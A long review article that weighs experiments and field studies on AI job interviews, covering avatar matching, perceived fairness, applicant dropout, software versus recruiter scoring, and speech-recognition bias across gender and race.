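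MCML's *How AI Avatars Shape Perceived Fairness* (2026) wrongly lists trust among the things the researchers measured after the rejection, even though two of them belong to that institute. TUM's *How fair does AI seem in job interviews?*, from the university's learning-technology centre, is more careful. It describes the trust ratings first, then the rejection, and treats trust and the fairness of the outcome as separate judgments.

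Participants who fully matched their avatars gave the outcome the highest fairness score, though by only 0.02 points. Nordqvist writes at one point that the participants most similar to their avatars were more likely to feel unfairly treated, but a list later in the article describes the result correctly.

Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, came closer to measuring a change in trust. They had 556 Americans play a puzzle game in teams of three. Before the game, the players rated how much they trusted AI and human managers in general, and male and female ones. Each team then got a manager, presented as human or AI and as male, female or of no stated gender. The manager supposedly gave a 50-pence bonus to the best player, but the choice was random. Players who didn't get the bonus came to see their manager as less trustworthy, competent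 and fair, and they judged female AI managers especially harshly.

A larger follow-up replicated the effect of the decision but not the effect of gender. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) used the same game in two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people. In the first, where players only read a description of the AI manager, its gender made no significant difference to their ratings, even among players who didn't win the bonus. Winning the bonus mattered much more. Winners rated their manager about half a standard deviation higher than the others did on both trust and fairness.

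In Han and colleagues' second experiment, players saw the AI manager's face. They rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, but the difference largely disappeared when the manager hadn't chosen them. Lau and colleagues suspect that identity matters more to people once they have been turned down, and this result is closer to the opposite. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because a game manager's gender isn't the same as a match between interviewer and candidate. Still, everyone in Lau and colleagues' experiment was rejected, so it can't show that rejection makes a match important.

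### Does a match matter more to Black candidates?

Lau and colleagues don't show whether Black and white participants reacted to matching in the same way. Their racial-match groups combine Black people who met a Black avatar with white people who met a white one. The average gap of 0.37 points in suspected ethnic bias could reflect equal gaps among Black and white participants, or a gap of about 0.7 points in one group and none in the other.

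Research on health information suggests that the second possibility is worth checking. In *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*, Loeb, Ravenell and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,904 American adults to watch videos about prostate cancer with different presenters. Black adults were more likely to trust a video with a Black presenter than one with a white presenter, while the presenter's race made no significant difference for white adults. These presenters were real people, but a pilot study of computer-generated clinicians, *Telehealth and racial disparities in colorectal cancer screening*, also found that a racial match raised the clinician's credibility more for Black participants than for white ones. In the survey by Conrad and colleagues, nearly all the preference for a virtual interviewer of one's own race came from Black respondents.

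This pattern may not carry over from medical advice to job interviews, because a patient may value a presenter who knows how a disease affects people like them, whereas a candidate mostly wants to be judged fairly. If it does carry over, the average effect of a racial match would understate the effect on Black candidates and overstate the effect on white ones.

The sample is too small to answer the question well. A test of racial matching among the 102 Black participants compares about 50 people with another 50. The partial-match result is even harder to break down, because splitting the four conditions by race and gender leaves only about 13 people in each group.

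### Why the two avatar experiments need not conflict

Biswas and colleagues found no sign that a virtual interviewer's race or gender affected candidates' experience. But they never tested whether matching the interviewer's race or gender to the candidate's made a difference, so their results don't contradict the later experiment's findings on matching.

Both experiments tested whether people prefer avatars of one race. Lau and colleagues found that Black avatars had an advantage of about a third of an SD, while Biswas and colleagues found no significant difference. But Biswas and colleagues' earlier experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 SD between Black and white interviewers, so it could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Alternatively, the advantage Lau and colleagues found, with almost the same number of participants, could be a false positive.

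The fairness ratings aren't directly comparable either, because Biswas and colleagues never gave participants a decision, while Lau and colleagues asked them about fairness only after rejecting them. The Black avatars in one experiment might also have been more appealing than those in the other. Both results are compatible with an interviewer's apparent race and gender having small effects that depend on the face, the candidate and the question.

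As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the matching experiment. If the true effect is 0.3 SD, a replication of the same size, 215 people, would detect the interaction only about 60% of the time. Comparing a full match directly with one type of partial match would take about 175 people in each condition for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, more than three times as many per condition as Lau and colleagues had.

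## Do some groups of candidates react differently to automated interviews?

In the first avatar experiment, Black participants found the interview fairer than white participants did, whichever avatar face they saw. A candidate's background may matter even when the interviewer's appearance doesn't. The closest test comes from two experiments in which people recorded interview answers for either a person or an algorithm to assess. People who had experienced little discrimination at work found the algorithm less fair than the person, while those who had experienced a lot rated the two about equally. Race and gender made no clear difference, though neither experiment was large enough to rule one out.

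Some studies suggest that women are slightly more wary of AI evaluation than men are. For disabled candidates and non-native speakers, there is little evidence beyond individual accounts.

### Two opposed expectations

Suppose Rosa thinks a recruiter once rejected her because of her race. She might welcome scoring software because it can't dislike her. Or she might expect it to have learned from recruiters like that one, or to misinterpret her speech. Both reactions are reasonable, and she could have both at once.

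To find out whether some groups react differently to automation, researchers have to compare how much each group's ratings change when software replaces a human interviewer. If one group rates an automated interview 6 out of 7 for fairness and another rates it 5, the first group may like automation more, or it may rate every interview a point higher. Biswas and colleagues had no human interviewers, so the gap they found between Black and white participants may have nothing to do with automation.

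### Past discrimination

Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*. In their first experiment, 209 American job seekers recorded answers about juggling deadlines, a conflict at work, and what set them apart from their peers. They believed they were trying out a real company's selection process. Before and after the interview, they read that either an algorithm or a company representative would assess the recording. In fact, neither did, and the videos never left the participants' computers. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 302 people in the UK.

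Participants rated the process less fair when an algorithm was the assessor, at 3.25 versus 3.56 on a five-point scale in the first experiment (a difference of 0.30 SD) and 3.08 versus 3.61 in the second (0.58 SD). They also found the employer less attractive.

The researchers also asked about past discrimination at work. The first survey covered unfair treatment because of age, gender, ethnic background or anything else. The second counted how many of five unfair events people had experienced, such as not getting a job for unfair reasons. These are approximate fairness ratings, calculated from the published estimates, for people one SD below and one SD above the average for past discrimination:

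| | Human assessor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, little discrimination | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| First experiment, much discrimination | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Second experiment, little discrimination | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Second experiment, much discrimination | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The gap between human and algorithm closes mainly because people with more experience of discrimination rated the human lower. They rated the algorithm only slightly higher than other people did. This looks more like distrust of people than the "bit of hope in algorithms" that Koch-Bayram and colleagues describe. In the second experiment, past discrimination affected how consistent and ethical people thought the algorithm was, compared with a human. It had no significant effect on how unbiased or accurate they thought it was, the ratings that hope in a neutral machine ought to raise.

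Promising neutrality did not help the employer either. In the second experiment, half the participants read that the company had chosen its assessor to prevent bias and prejudice. They rated fairness only 0.07 points higher than the other participants did, which could easily be chance, and the promise made no more difference to people who had experienced discrimination than to anyone else.

Researchers can't randomly assign people a history of discrimination, so the pattern may have another cause. People who are quick to notice unfairness might report more of it in their past and also expect more of it from the next recruiter.

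The algorithm's effect did not differ significantly by race or gender in either experiment. One reason may be that white and non-white participants reported almost the same amount of past discrimination (correlations of .00 and .01 with race). Women reported more than men in the first experiment but not in the second. The non-white group combined Asian, Black, Hispanic and mixed-race people, whose experiences may differ a lot. The samples were also small for detecting group differences. By a rough calculation, even the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a racial difference only if the algorithm's effects on the two groups differed by about 0.7 SD.

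In the second experiment, the algorithm lowered fairness ratings more among younger people, by 0.77 points among those aged about 23 and by 0.26 points among those aged about 50. If unfamiliar technology were the main problem, older people should have minded more. Koch-Bayram and colleagues point out that older workers experience more discrimination, which would fit their main result. The first experiment showed no effect of age, but only 12% of its participants were over 40.

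### Would women rather have an algorithm decide?

People can rate two procedures as equally fair and still prefer one when they have to choose. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) let 744 Americans choose whether an algorithm or another participant, acting as a manager, would make a hiring decision about them. The participants solved puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then did a third task that combined the two. The algorithm or manager saw two workers' gender and their scores on the first two tasks, then "hired" one of them for the third. Hired workers earned an extra 50 pence.

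Only 47% of workers chose the algorithm. The share rose to 59% when the algorithm ignored gender, even though the managers could still see workers' gender. So some of the reluctance came from the expectation that software will treat people according to their group. Showing workers the algorithm's formula made no clear difference.

The women in this experiment expected more bias from managers than from the algorithm. From a pool with equal numbers of men and women, they thought about 57 of every 100 people managers hired would be men, compared with about 53 for the algorithm. Yet women were no more likely than men to choose the algorithm. Men chose it about 6 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

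The estimates suggest why. For each additional man a woman expected managers to hire, compared with the algorithm, her chance of choosing the algorithm was only about 0.8 percentage points higher. A difference of four men therefore corresponds to about 3 points. Workers who were confident in their performance also chose the algorithm more often, and women were less confident than men, which offset most of that 3-point increase.

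The workers' expectations were also wrong. Women did better on the third task than men with the same earlier scores. When scores were similar, both the managers and the algorithm favoured women. The algorithm did so much more strongly, so any worker who avoided it for fear that it would favour men was mistaken.

This choice concerned test scores, not an interview, but it shows that people who expect bias from humans do not necessarily choose a machine. Conversely, in *Ruled by robots*, an online experiment about redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, but concern about biased decisions did not drive the preference.

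The human evaluator's gender may also matter. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites research by Pethig and Kroenung in which women's preference for an algorithm grew when the human alternative was a man. This supports the idea that expected discrimination makes software more attractive. But a woman who prefers the algorithm to a man might still prefer another woman to the algorithm, so the finding doesn't show that women particularly like automation. The paper also cites Zhang and Yencha, who found that women generally considered automated evaluation less acceptable than men did.

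Irlenbusch and colleagues had participants write job applications and then decide whether to submit them under four arrangements: a human evaluator, ChatGPT, or either one advised by the other. Compared with a human alone, ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. The difference between women and men is small. Among 1,000 of each, about 14 more women than men would decide not to apply. Participants were still reluctant to apply when a human was involved alongside ChatGPT.

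A person's taste for competition mattered more. ChatGPT mainly put off people who, in an earlier game, had shown little interest in competing. Women in this group underestimated how well they would do and applied least often, although ChatGPT rated their applications higher than any other group's.

Fear of gender bias in the software doesn't explain these results well, because hiding applicants' gender had no effect on who applied. Dargnies and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because their workers knew that the algorithm used gender in its predictions. Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants had no such information about ChatGPT. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite work by Ip, which found that qualified women were less likely to apply when they knew an algorithm might be biased, and that a gender-blind algorithm reversed this effect. Women may react less to automation in general than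 to specific reasons to expect bias against them.

### Disabled candidates and non-native speakers

The evidence here comes mostly from candidates' own accounts. Most of the 17 people Sakib and colleagues interviewed were students, and two had ADHD. Some of the Reddit posts came from people who described themselves as autistic or as having ADHD. We can learn from these accounts what can go wrong, but not how often it happens or whether a human interviewer would have been any better.

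Both interviewees with ADHD struggled with the silence. One relies on people's tone and facial reactions to stay focused, and had stopped paying attention by the third question. The other spent more time preparing how to act than what to say. An autistic Reddit user said that an employer's instruction to look at the camera throughout made it impossible to think about the question. Human interviewers can also misread someone who looks away, but they can rephrase a question or tell the candidate not to worry about looking away.

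Another autistic user blamed a string of rejections on software that judges eye contact and body language. This is a guess, since candidates rarely learn how an employer scored them, but it is plausible because some commercial systems score facial expressions.

Employers may offer adjustments, but usually only to candidates who disclose a condition. One of the interviewees with ADHD has stopped disclosing it because past adjustments were useless or backfired. This interviewee now asks to spread long interview rounds over several days on the pretext of a scheduling problem.

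Being alone with a camera suits some anxious people, however. One Reddit user preferred it to "being stared at by four people on Zoom", while another found that one-way interviews made their anxiety much worse. Employers may therefore learn little from a diagnosis about which format a candidate would prefer.

Three of the interviewees, all non-native speakers of English, said the software transcribed their answers badly. One of them puts on an American accent for such tools, but he had noticed that ChatGPT understood his natural one, so he concluded that the hiring software was out of date. Better AI elsewhere had raised his expectations, and a transcription error that he might once have accepted now seemed negligent to him. Invitations had also raised expectations with phrases such as "AI-based" or "our conversational platform", and some interviewees had used a practice link that looked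 nothing like the real interview.

In a follow-up experiment with 180 people, Sakib and colleagues tested possible improvements. Participants felt more capable and more in control when they could edit their responses. Re-recording an answer was useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. Editing might particularly help candidates whose accents cause transcription errors, provided the software scores the corrected text.

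### Not knowing what the AI wants

Several of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees did not know whether to smile, hold eye contact or use keywords, so they did whatever they thought a machine might reward. Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues measured this kind of behaviour in *From Opacity to Transparency*. Melancon publicised the study in a September 2026 University of Georgia press release, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*

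In the first main experiment, 466 people recorded two answers for an imaginary management job. One group read that a person would evaluate them, and another that an AI would. A third group read that an AI would evaluate them and got an explanation of what it would assess, how and why. On a seven-point scale, AI evaluation without an explanation raised deceptive embellishment, such as making up accomplishments or borrowing other people's experiences, by 0.45 points compared with human evaluation. It lowered honest self-promotion by the same amount and raised stress. With the explanation, all three were close to their levels under human evaluation.

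The researchers then repeated the test with 398 people applying for a real two-hour writing job that paid $50. Again, candidates facing the unexplained AI embellished more. People who watched the recordings rated these candidates' performance about 0.4 SD lower than that of candidates who had expected a human evaluator. An employer that doesn't explain its scoring can therefore make candidates look worse to recruiters who might watch the video later. Embellishment was still uncommon, averaging 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1.

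By contrast, an earlier experiment, *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020), associated automatic evaluation with less deceptive impression management. Candidates' beliefs about what the software scores highly may have changed since then, or may depend on what the employer tells them.

Lakhiwal and colleagues report no group differences in their abstract, and Melancon mentions none. In their online appendix, Lakhiwal and colleagues adjust the first experiment's results for gender, age, ethnicity and education. Men and women embellished about equally, and older participants slightly less than younger ones. But these are averages across all three kinds of evaluation, so they don't show whether the unexplained AI affected one group more than another. The experiment also had far too few Black participants to test this by race. Of the 26, 8 expected a human evaluator, 11 the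 unexplained AI and 7 the explained one.

Groups could still plausibly react differently. Some candidates have friends who have been through these interviews and can tell them what to expect, while others have to guess.

### Other explanations for group gaps

Different groups may use rating scales differently, but the privacy ratings in the first avatar experiment suggest this isn't the full explanation. Koch-Bayram and colleagues' experiments also show little sign of such a difference. After adjustment for other characteristics, non-white participants rated fairness only 0.09 points higher in the first of these experiments and 0.01 points higher in the second. But only about 25 participants in the first and 41 in the second were Black, so the results are weak evidence about Black participants.

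People may also differ in how readily they complain. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When fairness feels different*, women were more hesitant than men to voice concerns about algorithmic decisions at work, even in a study where they knew it was safe to do so. If the same is true of interviews, women's ratings may overstate how fair they think the process is.

Experience with the format could also matter. People tend to prefer what they know, and candidates may find their first automated interview more unsettling than later ones. Biswas and colleagues adjusted for interest in technology, but a candidate can be interested in technology without ever having recorded an interview answer.

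Low stakes are a weakness of nearly all this research. Lakhiwal and colleagues tested whether money changed their results by raising the performance bonus from $4 to $12 for 291 additional participants, and found much the same behaviour. Their paid writing job raised the stakes further, but neither the bonus nor the writing job is comparable to a job that someone needs to pay the rent.

The hardest problem is self-selection. Koch-Bayram and colleagues suspect that people willing to record themselves on video are more open to technology than most applicants, so the average dislike of algorithms may be stronger than they measured. If this selection works differently in different groups, it can also make groups with identical views appear to differ. For example, a study might invite 100 Black and 100 white people. In each group, 70 would rate an AI interview 6 out of 7 for fairness, and 30 distrust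 it and would rate it 3. If all the white people sign up but 20 of the distrustful Black people decline, the average rating is 5.6 among Black participants and 5.1 among white participants.

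## How do women and minority applicants fare when real employers automate interviews?

Field experiments with real applicants largely avoid the self-selection problem, because researchers can count the people who turn down an interview as well as those who complete it. In the most detailed one, Avery and colleagues found that women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, with no similar difference by race. Among those who completed it, software ranked women and under-represented minorities higher than professional recruiters did. These rankings don't show that the software was less biased, because nobody knows which scores were right.

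In a larger experiment in the Philippines, applicants were about half as likely to report gender discrimination after an AI interviewed them by phone as after a person did. That result is based on a small number of such reports.

### Who completes the interview

In 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators across the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly varied what came next:

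| Next step | Applicants | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live online interview with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview, by video or audio | 2,535 | 40% |

Requiring a recorded interview therefore cut participation by 45 percentage points, or about half. Some of this drop is due to effort, since clicking a link takes only seconds. But far fewer applicants dropped out when the interview was live, even though that also takes effort and has to be scheduled. With only 94 applicants, the 68% could be off by about 9 points either way, but even 59% is well above 40%.

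AI assessment explains little of the drop in completion. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower among applicants who read that AI would assess them than among those who expected a person, a difference that could be due to chance. Video lowered the completion rate by 6 percentage points compared with audio.

Strong candidates dropped out at about the same rate as others, which might concern an employer. Among applicants with CV scores in the top tenth, 92% continued when there was no interview, compared with 44% when there was a recorded one.

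Roughly 42% of men and 37% of women completed the recorded interview, a gap of 5.1 percentage points (p = .01). When there was no interview, women were, if anything, slightly more likely than men to continue. The recorded interview therefore reduced women's participation by about 7 points more than men's, though this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

The gender gap was about the same whether applicants expected AI or a human assessor, so there is no sign that women were avoiding the software in particular. These estimates are rough, though, and the gaps could still differ by several points. It is also unclear whether women were avoiding recorded interviews in particular, because the live group was too small to compare men and women. The gender gap in dropout might have been just as large in live interviews.

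The researchers found no such pattern for under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants. They grouped Asian applicants with white applicants because Asian people are well represented in technology jobs. Such broad categories could hide differences between the groups within them.

### Why applicants drop out

To find out what discouraged people, Avery and colleagues ran a second experiment with 606 Americans who had suitable skills and said they would apply for the advertised jobs. Each participant read an invitation to either a live online interview or a recorded video interview, then rated how likely they were to complete it on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.77 for the live interview and 8.01 for the recorded one.

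The recorded invitation made people expect more competition. They thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live interview. They also rated the recorded interview as less fair, at 6.64 out of 10 compared with 7.84 for the live one. The type of interview had no clear effect on their views of the salary, the working conditions, or the time and effort involved.

Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with a 0.38-point higher likelihood of completing the interview. The 1.2-point fairness gap therefore corresponds to about 0.46 of the 0.76-point drop in that likelihood, and the same calculation for competition gives about 0.15 points. Like the mediation analysis in the first avatar experiment, these correlations don't show cause, since someone who hates being recorded may both call the interview unfair and plan to skip it.

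The evidence on competition is stronger because the researchers also varied it directly. Participants rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 6.49 when they read that the employer had invited 75% of applicants, compared with 8.48 when the figure was 3%. If the effect is proportional, believing that 35% rather than 21% were invited would lower the rating by about 0.4 points, around half of the drop. Competition may therefore matter more than the correlations suggest.

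None of this explains why more women than men dropped out. Each extra point of perceived fairness predicted a rise of 0.45 points in the likelihood women reported and 0.33 points in the likelihood men reported, but the difference could be chance. Avery and colleagues don't report whether women considered recorded interviews less fair than men did.

### Dropout in other studies

Live AI interviews can lose most applicants too. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with an AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions for 30 to 40 minutes. About 75% of those invited did not complete the interview. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality predicted who dropped out, but together they explained less than 1% of the variation.

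Gender gaps in participation can still matter because they change the make-up of a pool of thousands of applicants, even when gender barely helps predict what any one applicant will do. The 5-point gap among the US technology applicants, for example, would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in who completed the interview.

These experiments were designed mainly to test whether AI interviews help recruiters choose candidates. In the first, 46% of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the AI's report passed a final interview with a person, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from résumés alone. The human interviewer didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. These pass rates combine all demographic groups, so they can't show which groups benefited. Two of the four authors were affiliated with micro1, which makes the AI interviewer.

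Surveys differ widely on how many people refuse AI interviews. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which 38% of candidates said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included one. The careers company Careerminds surveyed 1,000 full-time workers in the UK, and 11% said they would withdraw if the first interview was with AI, while another third said they would go ahead but feel uncomfortable (The Global Recruiter, *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular*, 2026).

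People who already have a job can most easily refuse AI interviews, which would fit a November headline in TechRadar, Cawley's *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (2026). The Careerminds survey covered only people in work, so it can't show whether they refuse more often than unemployed job seekers. The follow-up experiment by Avery and colleagues gives the idea little support. Participants who thought they could get more interviews or better pay elsewhere were no less willing to complete a recorded interview, though the situation was hypothetical.

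### The same interviews, scored twice

The researchers had both the platform's software and four professional recruiters score the recorded interviews, and analysed 1,019 candidates. The software read transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. These are the gaps between groups, in standard deviations:

| | Software | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average minus men's | +0.25 | −0.11 |
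| Under-represented minorities' average minus everyone else's | +0.19 | −0.14 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the recruiters' gender gap (p = .078). The software and the recruiters also scored many individuals differently, with a correlation of only .43 between their scores.

Differences in average scores affect who gets onto a shortlist. This table gives the make-up of the highest-scoring groups:

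| | All 1,019 candidates | Recruiters' top tenth | Software's top quarter | Software's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32.4% | 30.0% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

The recruiters' "top tenth" contains about a quarter of the candidates, because the recruiters gave so many identical scores that the cut-offs for the top tenth and the top quarter were the same. Men made up 62.9% of this group of about 250 people, compared with 42.2% of the software's top tenth, which had about 100. The software's top quarter is a fairer comparison. Men made up 48.1% of it, still almost 15 points lower than in the recruiters' group.

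Participation and scoring can pull in opposite directions. Suppose an employer invites 1,000 women and 1,000 men to record an interview, then shortlists the top quarter of those who do. At the rates in this experiment, the results would be roughly:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the interview | 370 | 420 |
| Make the recruiters' shortlist | 85 | 115 |
| Make the software's shortlist | 110 | 80 |

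The recruiters' scores widen the gap that dropout created, while the software's scores more than reverse it.

### Is the software less biased?

The software's shortlist is more diverse, but not necessarily less biased. It shortlisted about 30% of the women who completed the interview and 19% of the men, so it is reasonable to ask whether it had an adverse impact on men.

We can't tell which rater was biased without knowing how good the answers were. If women's answers were 0.25 SD better on average, the software got the gap right and the recruiters underrated women. If men and women did equally well, the software favoured women by more than the recruiters favoured men. If women's answers were 0.1 SD better, the software overrated women and the recruiters underrated them.

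Some of women's lead in the software's scores reflects other differences between the applicants. When Avery and colleagues adjusted for those differences, women's lead fell from 0.19 to about 0.10 points on a five-point scale. The lead of under-represented minorities hardly changed, from 0.14 to 0.12 points.

The raters also had different information. Recruiters could react to a candidate's face, accent or voice, which may have biased them. But they could also hear how clearly someone spoke, and communication was part of what they had to rate. If recruiters also scored the transcripts and their gender gap disappeared, something in the recordings must have caused it, though it still wouldn't be clear whether recruiters were showing prejudice or judging a relevant skill.

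The paper gives neither the recruiters' gender nor their race, so we also cannot tell whether they favoured people like themselves. They may have lived in a different country from the applicants, because a chart shows their working hours in "IST", which can mean Indian, Irish or Israeli time. There were only four recruiters, all from one firm, so their preferences may differ from those of recruiters in general. The software learned from the ratings of other human experts, so its disagreement with the recruiters may partly reflect differences between the two groups of people.

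Other hiring software has produced the opposite pattern. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications were for positions where the results of a screening algorithm were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. These algorithms did not score interviews, but the results show that automation doesn't reliably help minority applicants.

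### Which scores predict later jobs?

Avery and colleagues tested the scores against candidates' later job outcomes. About a year after the applications, they found LinkedIn profiles for around 80% of the candidates and checked whether each had a new job or role, and about 44% did.

Candidates whom the software scored 1 standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to get a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the software's figure was 6.8 points and the recruiters' fell to 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction. Among candidates who had been unemployed, only the software's scores predicted who found work. The software also gave higher scores to people with senior job titles.

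The paper describes the software as generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters. But the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level for the two outcomes the researchers chose in advance, getting a new job and leaving unemployment. It is clearly significant only for seniority, which they added later. Even the software's scores explained only 2% of the variation in who got a new job.

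Getting a new job is also an imperfect sign of ability, because it depends on other things, such as how hard someone is looking. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, 21% of people who completed but failed the AI interview had a new job five months later, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Software that detected motivation could predict new jobs well without being much better at identifying who would do the work well.

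Other employers' biases affect the outcome too. If women found jobs less often than men with the same software score, the software might have overrated the women or employers might have discriminated against them, and we couldn't tell which from LinkedIn profiles. The software gave women and minorities higher scores, so its success does not seem to come simply from copying discrimination against them. But some technology employers may have been trying to hire more people from these groups, which would make the same scores look more accurate.

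The researchers found that the scores predicted who would find a new job about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other candidates. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out bias. If the software had added half a point to every woman's score, women with higher scores would still have found jobs more often than women with lower ones, and this comparison would have given the same result.

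### First impressions and time of day

Avery and colleagues also looked for flaws in the recruiters' judgment that might explain why they predicted less well. One is anchoring, or letting the first answer influence later ratings. The recruiters' ratings of the first answer correlated at more than .80 with their ratings of every later answer. For the software, these correlations were only .49 to .56. Later questions barely improved how well the recruiters' scores predicted new jobs, while each one improved the software's predictions.

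Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The recruiters' ratings of the later answers correlated even more strongly with one another, at over .83, so the first answer doesn't seem to have had a special influence. The recruiters may have formed a general impression of each person and applied it to every answer. Some of the consistency could also be justified, since someone who speaks clearly in one answer will usually do so in the next, which the software couldn't detect. A better test would have a different recruiter rate each answer.

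The evidence on time of day is stronger because each recruiter assessed about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days. Scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. Over the same hours, they became less predictive of who would get a new job.

Nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, which is partly why so many candidates tied for the top places.

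These flaws make scores less accurate for everyone, but they don't by themselves explain why the recruiters ranked men above women. Anchoring would explain the gap only if first impressions favoured men, and fatigue only if tired recruiters relied more on stereotypes. The researchers didn't test whether the gender gap grew during the day. Giving recruiters shorter shifts could therefore make scores more accurate without making the shortlist more diverse.

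### Live AI interviews in the Philippines

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, software could assess the interviews but didn't conduct them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the reverse with applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs, about 60% of whom were women. "Anna AI", a voice system from PSG Global Solutions, interviewed applicants by phone. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording and transcript and made the hiring decision.

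The firm received 70,884 applications and randomised the 67,056 eligible ones. About 40,000 went to the AI and 13,600 to human interviewers, and the rest could choose. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The AI group was also more likely to start the job and to still be there a month later. One reason may be that the AI covered an average of 6.8 planned topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. These figures combine men and women, so they don't show whether either group gained more.

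The evidence on gender comes from a survey of applicants, in which 3.30% of respondents in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% in the human group (p = .02). In an article from Chicago Booth, his business school, Jabarian highlights this result as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some of the biases found in other studies.

However, the survey measured perceived bias, and only 14% of the people invited took it. The human group's figure comes from just 22 reports among 346 people. If about ten fewer of them had reported discrimination, the two rates would have been equal. The researchers also compared the groups on more than a dozen survey measures, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance.

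Applicants in the two groups rated the fairness of their interviews about equally (p = .68), so most did not find the AI fairer. This may be consistent with the drop in discrimination reports, since a fall from 6% to 3% would hardly move an average. In both groups, a recruiter listened to the applicant's voice before deciding, so replacing the interviewer didn't remove the chance of human bias in the decision.

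A 2026 review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The study was also done in partnership with the firm that uses the interviewer, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after it ended.

Applicants in this experiment were far more willing to be interviewed by AI than the low completion rates elsewhere might suggest. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI over a person. Convenience probably explains much of this willingness, because the AI could interview people at any time, including right after they got the invitation.

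## Can the scoring of recorded interviews be biased?

Scoring can be biased whether people or software do it. When Avery and colleagues had both score the same interviews, their scores for women and minorities differed, and it wasn't possible to tell from the data which were right. Other researchers have tested the steps of scoring separately, which shows more clearly where a group can be put at a disadvantage.

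Speech recognition is less accurate for some groups than for others, but in the most direct test the difference hardly affected candidates' scores. A candidate's name has little effect on recent language models, though they rate non-native writing lower, much as people do. A tool can pass a standard check for discrimination across all its customers and still fail it for a particular job.

### People watching recordings

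A recording can show raters things the candidate would never mention, such as a cot or a religious picture in the background. *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters in two studies. In the first, professional hiring managers rated mock interviews by 626 people. In the second, trained raters assessed 523 real applicants to competitive education programmes. The researchers also noted each candidate's clothes, how tidy the room was, any technical problems, and anything in the background that hinted at a personal or legally protected status.

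Video backgrounds that revealed something about the candidate were very rare and had no relation to the ratings. Problems with recording quality were also rare and had a modest relation to the ratings. So backgrounds probably cause little bias overall, but this is weaker evidence about the few candidates whose backgrounds do reveal something. If only 10 of the 523 applicants had such a background, the study had about a two in three chance of missing a penalty of half a standard deviation.

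Some raters in the second study followed a standardised procedure and others did not. Standardisation reduced bias related to the candidate's sex, but not bias related to other characteristics. The large studies of structured interviews found almost no effect of similarity between interviewer and candidate. Their finding is compatible with this result, because they did not test for a bias that all raters share.

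### From speech to text

Software that scores transcripts first has to transcribe the speech accurately. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If Rosa says 300 words in her two minutes, an error rate of 6% means about 18 mistakes.

Modern systems can handle a range of accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used synthetic voices in six accents to test three AI models that take in speech directly. Two of the models transcribed every accent with an error rate between 5.8% and 9.1%, or 17 to 27 mistakes in an answer like Rosa's. Real candidates speak less clearly than synthetic voices and often have poor microphones, so the gaps between accents may be wider in practice.

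Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether speech recognition mistakes change interview scores. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, in five ways, one by hand and four with software. The commercial services were biased in nearly all the comparisons between native and non-native speakers of English, white people and people of colour, and men and women.

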